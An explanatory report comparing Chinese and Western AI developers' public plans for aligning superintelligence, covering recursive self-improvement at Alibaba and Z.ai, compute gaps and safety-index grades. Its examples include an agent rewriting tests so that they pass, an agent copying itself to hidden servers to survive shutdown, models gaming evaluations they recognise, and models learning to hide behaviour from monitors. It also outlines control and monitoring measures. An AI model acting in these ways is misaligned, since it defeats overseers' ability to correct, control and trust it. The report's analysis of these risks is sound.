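# Chinese AI Developers' Public Plans for Aligning Superintelligence

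## Background: superintelligence, alignment and China's AI developers

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it. Several Chinese companies say they are working towards it or towards human-level AI, and Chinese officials say that AI must stay under human control. Chinese developers, like American ones, still have to work out how to keep a superintelligent system under control.

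### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across cognitive tasks. A single system that could do the work of a tax accountant, a programmer and a translator about as well as people in those jobs would come close. Superintelligence is a higher standard, which chess programs illustrate in one narrow field. The best programs beat every human player, and no grandmaster can check their moves by out-calculating them. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in engineering, biology, law and persuasion as well.

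Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent (a model that programs on its own) to make a broken program pass its tests. The agent could repair the program or rewrite the tests so that anything passes. The tests would pass either way, but the programmer wanted the program repaired. Superalignment is the alignment of systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Such a coding agent might submit a million-line change with a design that no engineer at the company understands, and someone would still have to decide whether to approve it.

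Loss of control is a situation in which AI acts outside anyone's effective control. For example, an agent might copy itself to servers its developer does not know about and keep running there after the developer shuts down the original. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. It classifies loss of control as a malfunction and treats malicious use separately. Loss of control can occur without an ill-intentioned user.

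Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of improvement. A model might find a cheaper way to train its successor, and the successor might find the next saving sooner. Bengio and colleagues cite AI that speeds up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030. This makes alignment harder, partly because a flaw in one generation can pass into the next before anyone finds it.

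### Why refusing bad requests is the easier problem

Much everyday safety work involves getting chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malware. People can do this work because they can tell a good answer from a bad one. A typical example is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, gave them to the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and used other models to grade the replies. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without the malicious framing. The developer can see this failure, train against it and run the test again.

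Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings. People compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This depends on the raters recognising the right answer. Once the model knows more than they do, raters reward whatever convinces them. If they can't spot the flaw in a persuasive reactor design, they rate it as highly as a sound one, and training then reinforces the model's tendency to persuade.

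Tests also become less useful when a model can tell that it is being tested, since it could pass by behaving well only then. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

High refusal scores are weak evidence that a company could align a superhuman system. Refusal training governs what a model does when a user asks for something harmful, whereas alignment also covers what it does during harmless tasks. A model could refuse every request for malware and still pursue the wrong aim in a legitimate task. A developer can usually patch a chatbot that gives a bad answer, but a system able to outmanoeuvre its developer might prevent the developer from fixing it.

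People may still be able to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Hospital boards already oversee surgeons whose work they could not do, by relying on track records and second opinions. But a board can assume that its surgeons are not all making the same mistake or hiding it together, which is not a safe assumption about many copies of one model.

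### Developers, institutes and regulators

In the United States, it is mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that compete to build the most capable, or "frontier", models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts this with China, where dozens of companies produce competitive models. These companies fall roughly into large technology groups and startups.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has a team called Qwen that makes the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. All three can pay for AI with money from their other businesses.

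DeepSeek, the best known of the startups, grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund and became famous in early 2025, when its model set off a crash in American technology shares. It is a small company, and Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, puts its staff at one-twentieth of Anthropic's at the end of 2025. Z.ai makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. When it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Its revenue the year before was $105 million. Moonshot AI, led by chief executive Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax, a Shanghai startup, also makes its own models. Gul also lists Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. Because there are so many developers, a plan from any one of them would cover only a fraction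 of the AI that China produces.

State-backed institutes are a different kind of body. Government funds or sponsors them, and their main business is research. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are the best-known examples. They publish models and safety papers, but they do not decide what DeepSeek trains or when Alibaba releases it, so a proposal from Shanghai AI Laboratory binds no company. (The boundary with universities is blurrier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, credits the GLM-4.6 model of September 2025 to Z.ai and Tsinghua jointly.)

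According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the government's internet regulator, before it can legally launch the model in China. The technical standards behind that process come largely from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. These standards specify what companies should test for, not what the companies believe about superintelligence.

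### Open-weight models

Training a model adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. To test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, they had to send queries to a service.

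Most leading Chinese companies release their best models openly, according to 80,000 Hours, while the leading American ones mostly keep theirs closed. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and CAISI warns that users who host a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

### How far behind, and with how many chips

By most measures of the gap in time, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly six to eight months. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests), Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. It found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3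 six to seven months behind closed models on cyber skills alone.

Estimates of the gap between the two countries' models differ. Caixin Global (2026) reported near parity, with a gap of 2.7% between their top models in Stanford University's AI Index. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's models may fall behind by up to nine months, partly because of export controls.

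The figure depends heavily on which tests it includes. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 78%. CAISI keeps that test private, so developers cannot have trained on it. The leading models' scores differ less on easy or familiar tests than on harder ones, which is a reason to trust the estimates in months over a single percentage. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competing governments, but Epoch AI, which belongs to neither, reaches a similar estimate.

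The gap in computing power is far larger. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match the peak speed of a mixed stock of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. It holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Its capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to the November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

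Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, so the available figures are estimates. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch AI's analysts used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much power they draw, and then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. The analysts used the capacity of the site's electrical substation and backup generators as a cross-check. Epoch AI projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

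National totals are less certain than figures for a single site. In a study, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million H100 chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That total includes smuggled chips and about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms access remotely through foreign cloud services. The institute also estimates that the United States has roughly a 16-fold lead in computing power for training.

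China's AI developers are limited by a shortage of chips rather than electricity. Qian points out that China generates about twice as much power as the United States, but that this cannot make up for the advanced chips and memory it lacks. Nvidia has 73 times Huawei's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need in quantity, in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it still to have 11 times as much in 2028. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the shortage affects startups most because they are also short of capital.

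Observers disagree about why a 16-fold disadvantage has led to a lag of only six or seven months. 80,000 Hours credits DeepSeek with getting more out of fewer chips. The Institute for Progress stresses distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Beijing has rejected American accusations that Chinese developers do this aggressively and maliciously.

If the lag held, Chinese developers would face the superalignment problem within a year of their American competitors. But it may not hold, because the past lag comes from a period when people still did most of the research, and recursive self-improvement would probably favour whoever has the most computing power.

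### Reading the Chinese

Some of the terms above have Chinese equivalents that do not map neatly onto English.

| Chinese | Usual English | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| *anquan* (安全) | safety, security | One word for both |
| *shikong* (失控) | loss of control | Also an everyday word, used of a skidding car |
| *kekong* (可控) | controllable | Can refer to control by the state, the company or the user |
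| *duiqi* (对齐) | alignment | Literally "to line up" |
| *chaoji duiqi* (超级对齐) | superalignment | A specialist term |
| *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) | AGI | Can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much weaker claim |
| *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能) | superintelligence | Chinese writers also use the English "ASI" |

*Anquan* is the most troublesome term to translate because it means both safety (the system does no harm by accident) and security (nobody attacks or subverts it). In official use, it also covers the political security of the state. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed a pledge with *anquan* in its title, and the English version translated the word as "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw the pledge as showing a surprising consensus between Chinese and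 Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk.

The China Media Project disputes that reading and points to standards the CAC released a few months later, with input from ten of the 17 signatories. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. A company could meet many of these requirements by filtering political speech, without addressing the risk of a system escaping its developer's control.

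The objection is right about the word, but it does not show that the companies meant only censorship. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, argues that *anquan* in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international worries about existential risk, so its meaning has to be judged from context. It concerns control of the technology when a passage pairs it with *shikong* or describes an AI system evading human oversight, but not when a passage pairs it with content, ideology or social stability, even if the official English translation is "AI safety".

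## What would count as a plan for aligning superintelligence

An alignment plan is a developer's public account of how it will align and control superhuman systems. It includes the methods, the points at which someone must decide whether to continue, and the people who decide. A plan may turn out to be wrong, but it must be specific enough for outsiders to notice when the company departs from it. A company can write clearly about keeping AI under control without having such a plan.

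### Five things that resemble a plan

An ambition is what a company wants to build. For example, one of three core goals that OpenAI published in June 2026 is to "build an automated AI researcher", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. This goal does not help anyone judge whether OpenAI could control the result.

A principle is a statement of how things ought to be, such as "AI must stay under human control". OpenAI lists "human control" among the five principles that guide its safety work. Hardly anyone disagrees with this principle, so endorsing it is weak evidence that a company has a plan. A company could endorse it whether it had solved alignment or never thought about it.

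A voluntary pledge is a company's promise to do something, usually made alongside other companies and with no penalty for breaking it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers, including the French company Mistral, promised to write safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found no published framework from Mistral.

A safety framework is harder to tell from a plan. In it, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold, as Anthropic does in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). These rules specify when a company must act, but they may not specify how it would make the model safe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, explains that once a model is capable of high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic must describe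 the model's capabilities and how the company monitors it. Anthropic could meet that requirement without knowing how to make the model safe.

A research agenda lists what a team intends to study. In December 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, announced that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and work on more practical problems. A team can follow its agenda for years and find nothing while the company continues to train stronger models, because the agenda doesn't make training depend on the research results.

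### The Future of Life Institute's definition

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It asks whether each developer has an "existential safety strategy", meaning a published, detailed and credible account of how the company will manage catastrophic risks from AGI and superintelligence.

The first part is technical alignment and control. A company should have a research programme that is highly likely to solve the core problems very soon. The company should also be able to show that it would detect a misaligned system and stop it from escaping human control, and it should have a protocol for responding to serious warning signs.

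The second part is planning for the arrival of AGI. Here the institute looks for clear criteria for halting development or deployment, and for a plan for developing cyber defences that could hold off terrorist groups and well-resourced states.

The third part of a plan is governance after superintelligence is built. The company should explain who would control a superintelligent system, how the company would prevent its own insiders from using the system to seize political power, and how people would share in the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

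This definition is much wider than alignment. A company with an excellent method for controlling superhuman systems but no view on unemployment would not meet it. It also requires a programme "highly likely" to succeed "very soon", which is close to requiring a solution, and no company has one. The most useful parts for judging alignment plans are the protocol for warning signs and the criteria for halting, since a company could write both today.

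The institute asks its reviewers to grade on a fixed scale, so that a company gets no credit for merely being better than its rivals.

| Grade | What the reviewers should have found |
|---|---|
| A | A comprehensive strategy based on evidence, with quantitative safeguards and research plans for alignment and for preventing loss of control |
| B | Clear alignment objectives and technical routes likely to prevent a catastrophe |
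| C | General preparedness and research, with few technical or measurable safeguards |
| D | Vague or incomplete plans and little technical rigour |
| F | No credible strategy, with safeguards missing or the company adding to the risk |

A company therefore needs numbers to earn an A. The institute separately checked whether any of the nine companies had published a quantitative limit on the risk of its control or alignment failing, and found that none had.

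Reviewers grade a company on its strategy, but also on how it monitors the models it uses internally, how much safety research it publishes and how much it supports researchers elsewhere. Each reviewer decides how to weigh these factors, and the institute averages their grades. A developer with no strategy can therefore avoid an F by publishing good safety research.

The institute also has its own views on superintelligence, and another indicator in its index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who disagrees with that call might give less weight to how harsh the grades are. It is easier to check whether a company has a strategy at all, because the companies' documents are public.

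### How three Western developers measure up

Of the three leading Western developers, OpenAI came closest to a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

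The team's method was to work upwards from a system that people could still check. It would first build an AI alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. It would then run that system on vast amounts of computing power to do the research needed to align stronger systems. Everything depended on being able to trust the first automated researcher, and OpenAI described three steps for getting there:

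1. Train it with the help of other AI systems, which would assist in judging work that people find hard to evaluate.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that the team's methods catch the worst cases.

OpenAI also defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. That is a strict standard, because the company could not meet it by declaring itself satisfied. But the announcement contained no rule for what OpenAI would do if superintelligence arrived before the solution, only the hope that the team's findings would let the company and others "plan appropriately".

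The plan failed on resources. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received close to 20%, only a far smaller share of the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

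Google DeepMind's main document, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives much more technical detail but covers less powerful systems. It describes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. The first is to train the model well, using AI to help people judge its work and identifying the tasks that most need this supervision. The second assumes that this training has failed, so the developer limits what the model can access and monitors what it does. The document warns against training the model on the monitor's verdicts, since the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The developer would then use the results from both to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe.

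Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory. They consider systems that match or exceed 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave "novel risks from superintelligence" for future work. So their paper is not a plan for aligning superintelligence, and they do not present it as one.

They stop there even though they see no fundamental barrier at the human level and think it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. Their reason is that they expect no large jump in general capability without a matching rise in inputs such as computing power and research effort. If they are right, a developer can test its methods on each generation of models and fix them before the next. They think a single leap from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen.

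Anthropic has published its agenda in several documents, which the Future of Life Institute summarised in December 2025. In 2023 the company described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment will prove to be, and named six areas of research. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a 2027 target for tools that can reliably detect most problems in a model. Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposed continuous testing and overlapping safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses.

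Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, which looks more like a plan. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The roadmap has had goals for security, preventing misuse, policy and alignment. But on 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired its only alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective. Part of that goal was to check a sample of training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

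Anthropic still assesses its models' alignment and publishes the constitution, but it retired the goal at an awkward time. In the same roadmap, the company considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams, including those that build AI. It has dated goals for the physical security of its data centres but none for the alignment of its models.

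The gap also weakens Anthropic's safety framework. Under version 3.0, as GovAI explains, Anthropic must pursue the relevant roadmap goals once its models can automate research, so the strength of that commitment depends on which goals the roadmap lists. The blogger thezvi had already objected, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic calls these goals public but not commitments.

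Some outsiders have tried to work out Anthropic's strategy from its conduct. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers that the company means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead to do alignment research. That may be right. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a strategy of building AI carefully and drawing competitors into a "Race to the Top" on safety. A plan would have to spell out the alignment part of that strategy, "strong technical methods for shaping the AI's behavior".

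The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the alignment goal was removed from the roadmap. It found no explicit strategy for ensuring control or alignment at any of the three companies. The reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six developers, three of them Chinese, an F. The top three scored higher because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant pieces of safety research published by Anthropic since 2023, 40 by Google DeepMind and 28 by OpenAI. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

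When the institute asked the companies whether they had a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial, Anthropic said it had an internal one. OpenAI said its plan was public and pointed to the page with the five principles.

The institute's verdict on OpenAI is fair, but the company has parts of a plan. It monitors its internal coding agents with a system that reads their full conversations and reasoning and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Its safety framework lists other measures for controlling a model that might be misaligned, such as requiring human approval for an agent's actions and keeping logs that nobody can edit. These measures are for models that people can still mostly follow, and OpenAI has not explained publicly how they would work on a system far more capable than its overseers.

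### Planning for systems nobody has seen

It may be unreasonable to ask for a more detailed plan. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that no AI company has solved alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) summarises his explanation that developers grow large models through repeated optimisation more than they design them. By his account, researchers can identify individual mechanisms in a model but cannot explain the whole, and they find it increasingly hard to tell how capable it is. If a developer cannot predict its next model, a detailed plan for one several generations later would be largely guesswork.

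This is a good argument against demanding a finished solution, and a company that published one today would deserve suspicion. But a plan can state decision points and tests without stating a solution. Before a drug trial starts, the people running it do not know whether the drug works, yet they routinely write down the doses, the side effects that would stop the trial, and who has the authority to stop it.

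An AI developer could do the same. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that it had no solution, but it still described a test it could run without one, which was to train some models to be misaligned and see whether its detection methods found them. To base decisions on this test, a company would have to set a failure threshold and say what happens if it is crossed. For example, it might declare that if its auditors miss more than one in 20 planted flaws, no model of that generation may do AI research without a person approving each step. Outsiders could then debate whether the threshold is right.

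Given this uncertainty, Pachocki says AI development should go only as fast as confidence in safety allows. That principle would become part of a plan if OpenAI specified what evidence would justify that confidence and who can order a halt when the evidence is missing. thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic, accepting that a company cannot know all its red lines in advance but considering it a bad sign if the company cannot name any.

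Tests written in advance cover only the failures that somebody imagined, and a model that recognises a test could pass it without being safe. A developer will therefore have to revise its plan as it learns, and outsiders need to be able to see the revisions. Anthropic does this well by keeping an archive of its old roadmap goals and giving reasons for changing them, so anyone can see that it dropped an alignment goal and why.

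### A checklist

To count as an alignment plan, a document needs at least a method and a trigger that obliges the company to carry it out. The other three items on the list affect how credible the plan is.

1. Method: what will the developer do to align a system whose work people cannot reliably judge? Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does not count.
2. Trigger: which test result, capability or date obliges the company to change course, and what must it then do? "When necessary" is too vague.
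3. Responsible person: who decides, and can that person stop a training run or a release against the wishes of colleagues who want to go ahead?
4. Resources: how many people and how much computing power will the work get, as a share of what total and over what period? OpenAI's 20% shows why the total and the period matter.
5. Outside check: who beyond the company can see whether it is keeping to the plan, and can they publish what they find? A developer may have good reason to keep some details from attackers, as Anthropic does with its roadmap, but it can still show the full version to an independent evaluator.

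## What Chinese companies say they are building

Alibaba and Z.ai have both named superintelligence as a goal, which gives them more reason to write a plan for aligning it than a company that only wanted to sell chatbots would have. Both now use their models to help build better ones. Their leaders differ in how much they say about keeping superintelligence under control.

### Alibaba's three stages

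On 24 September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a keynote at the Apsara Conference, the company's annual cloud computing event in Hangzhou. Its title was "The Path Toward ASI", according to the full English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). Wu called AGI inevitable, but only a beginning. He expected superintelligence to solve problems in medicine, energy and even interstellar travel, and he described three stages on the way there:

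1. Emergence of intelligence, or "learning from humans". Models absorb the knowledge that people have put on the internet, and learn to converse and reason.
2. Autonomous action, or "assisting humans". People set goals, and AI breaks them into steps, uses tools and writes code. Wu placed the AI of 2025 here.
3. Self-iteration, or "surpassing humans". AI learns from raw data about the physical world instead of from human summaries. It also builds its own training infrastructure, improves its data pipelines and upgrades its own architecture.

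The third stage is recursive self-improvement, though Wu uses a different term. He expected an early form of superintelligence to emerge from countless rounds of action and feedback, after which technology would advance beyond what humans can imagine. People set the goals in his second stage, but he gave them no role in the third. He also predicted that models on all kinds of devices would keep updating their own parameters. If so, developers could learn little from a pre-release safety test about how a model would behave a year later.

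Wu said nothing in the speech about alignment or loss of control. He came closest when he asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own, and answered, "We are optimistic about the future." He then described programmers giving a single instruction and having a finished system the next morning. Alibaba mentioned "human preference alignment" in its product announcements that day, as one of the benchmark categories in which its new Qwen3-Max model did well. Those benchmarks test chatbots and don't measure whether people could control a superhuman system.

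Commentators disagree about how seriously to take Wu. In a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the writer Afra described him as a believer and called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelised superintelligence. ChinaTalk's editor also found him sincere but thought Alibaba's share price explained the speech better. Investors had just rewarded Alibaba for its cloud growth and for repeating its promise to spend about $50 billion on AI infrastructure over three years.

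At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Wu again described three stages ending in superintelligence (zhangxinyue, 2025). At the next Apsara Conference, on 22 September 2026, he named recursive self-improvement as the route to superintelligence, according to the DoNews article *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026).

Alibaba (2026) announced that its flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, had run 33 cycles of self-improvement over a month, in which it designed the training pipeline, validated data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors. Its score on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba credits other training techniques with part of that gain, so self-improvement accounts for less than five points. In a separate experiment, the model worked for more than 60 hours on redesigning a chip component and reduced the component's area by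 42%.

Accounts of the month-long run differ on how much people took part. 李 writes that humans had "zero participation", while Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) says Wu spoke of progress with "limited human involvement". This detail matters most for control, because an engineer who had to approve each cycle could have stopped a bad one. Alibaba's phrase "fully automated" suggests that no such approval was required.

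Alibaba next plans to build models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, up to about four times the size of Qwen3.8-Max, as steps towards superintelligence. Wu predicted that machines would end up "shouldering 99.9% of all Thinking", according to Mint's *Alibaba launches new AI chip* (2026). That would leave people with 0.1% of the thinking, including any they do to check the machines. In 李's account, Wu talked about aligning AI with human culture, aesthetics and values, but he was explaining why models need to understand voices, images and facial expressions, not how people would control them.

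### Z.ai's self-training model

Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has said more than Wu about control and has been more explicit about handing AI development to AI. In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, titled "The Great Wave Has Come", he announced a two-year "Touch High" plan that puts research ahead of quick commercial returns. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, as translated in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*.

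Tang defines AGI as the sum of all humanity's intelligence, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Most people would call that superintelligence, but he uses the term ASI for what comes later. He describes the path from AGI to ASI as already laid out and irreversible. In support, he cites a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, on how superintelligence could arrive even if no single model surpassed human level. If the number of human-level systems grew tenfold a year, there would be 100 million after five years, freely sharing what they learned, and together they would amount to a superintelligence.

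The plan has four parts. Two of them, long tasks and teams of autonomous agents, resemble work at every leading developer. The third is "fully self training", in which Z.ai would have AI systems compete with each other to generate new training data, and would let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Tang says the purpose is to stop the physical limits of human engineers from limiting the speed of improvement.

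Tang most wanted to stress the fourth part. The Standard translates its name as "ultimate security governance", while Mint (2026), in a report from the Wall Street Journal, has "extreme safety governance". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety", but the context here favours "safety". Tang rejects safety patches added from outside and wants to write human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's value function as basic axioms. He also promises to invest on the order of ten billion in mechanistic interpretability, to find out why a model decides as it does. He does not name a currency. Ten billion yuan would be roughly $1.5 billion, although Mint reports "billions of dollars".

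Tang then writes in his letter that the pursuit of superintelligence and research on superalignment must advance together. Wu's 2025 speech contains nothing comparable. But Tang doesn't say what Z.ai would do if the alignment research fell behind, so the statement commits the company to little. He also praises open release as the basis of real safety, because many people can then inspect and supervise the technology. That argument is reasonable for today's models, but it works less well for a self-rewriting system, since a sandbox contains only the copy that Z.ai runs itself.

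Two months later, the self-training system had a budget. Z.ai raised $5 billion from investors in September 2026 and told the Hong Kong stock exchange on the 13th that about 60% of the net proceeds would go to its next models and its "fully self-training system", according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026). 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) gives the technical part of the announcement. The next GLM model will train in environments that the previous GLM built, which Z.ai itself calls a closed loop of recursive self-improvement. The loop covers three things:

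- Data. Models generate training material by playing against each other, and filter it with rules, test runs and reviews by other models. People check samples.
- Environments. Agents collect real tasks, try them, write the programs that verify the answers and confirm that each task has a solution.
- Infrastructure. The model helps to write and optimise the software that trains and runs it.

In the second of these, a model writes the tests that define success when its successor is trained. If a test accepts a shortcut, the successor learns the shortcut, and a person who checks only samples may never see it.

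Tang described the infrastructure work in a post on 17 September. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that an agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the work to get a related model running on Chinese-made chips, and that throughput rose 3.2-fold within two weeks. "We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists," Tang wrote. He added that people still define the goals, build the feedback environments and review every high-risk change. Human review of high-risk changes is a real control, and more specific than anything in Wu's speeches, though his description leaves open who decides which changes count as high-risk.

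The post also explains why the loop works. Z.ai's engineers found that agents usually got stuck because they didn't know why something had got worse, and rarely because they couldn't write code. An agent that saw throughput had fallen by 20% knew there was a fault but not where to look. So the team gave agents what Tang calls dense feedback: signals that are local, easy to obtain and objectively verifiable. In one case an agent found that a piece of code was repeating the same calculation four times, and rewrote it to run 1.71 times as fast. Nobody has a signal like that for whether a model more capable than its overseers shares their aims, so self-improvement can speed up the measurable parts of AI development without advancing alignment.

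In early November, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that also creates new risks for human oversight.

### Tencent, ByteDance and the startups

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, joined from OpenAI in December 2025. At a Tencent Cloud conference in Beijing on 5 June 2026, he said the most important thing was to establish a long-term organisation in China devoted to AGI. It would combine solid basic training of models, useful products, and research on new paradigms. Alignment is not on that list, and the stated goal does not go beyond AGI. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026) has a transcript of the talk.

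Yao, Tang, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team all spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Z.ai held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao says that researchers in China still prefer safer problems. He says Chinese teams reproduce a result within months once someone has proved it possible, but few will take on a question that may have no answer. He was talking about long-term memory and continual learning, but superalignment is the same kind of question, and no foreign company has a finished solution to reproduce.

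In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. A research paper is weaker evidence of ByteDance's policy than a chief executive's speech would be. The paper sets out five stages of autonomy, as CNA explains in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. In the first, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. Later it chooses how to upgrade itself and what new experience it needs, and in the last it keeps refining the improvement methods themselves.

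This paper calls for strict safeguards, including verified testing environments that establish whether an update is safe and beneficial before anyone deploys it. It also calls for human supervision and a reliable way to tell whether a system is really becoming more capable, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. It gives no timetable. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself was "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Alibaba's chip experiment is a small step toward AI improving its own hardware, but people still have to manufacture the chip.

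Two of the startups have moved in the same direction with less fanfare. MiniMax researchers titled an article on their 2.7 model "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution" and described how the model updated its memory and built up skills while running training experiments. In August 2026, DeepSeek developed a harness, which is software that lets a model work through long tasks, run code and use other programs with less supervision. The harness is a product and isn't evidence either way about whether DeepSeek's leaders expect superintelligence.

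### AGI without superintelligence?

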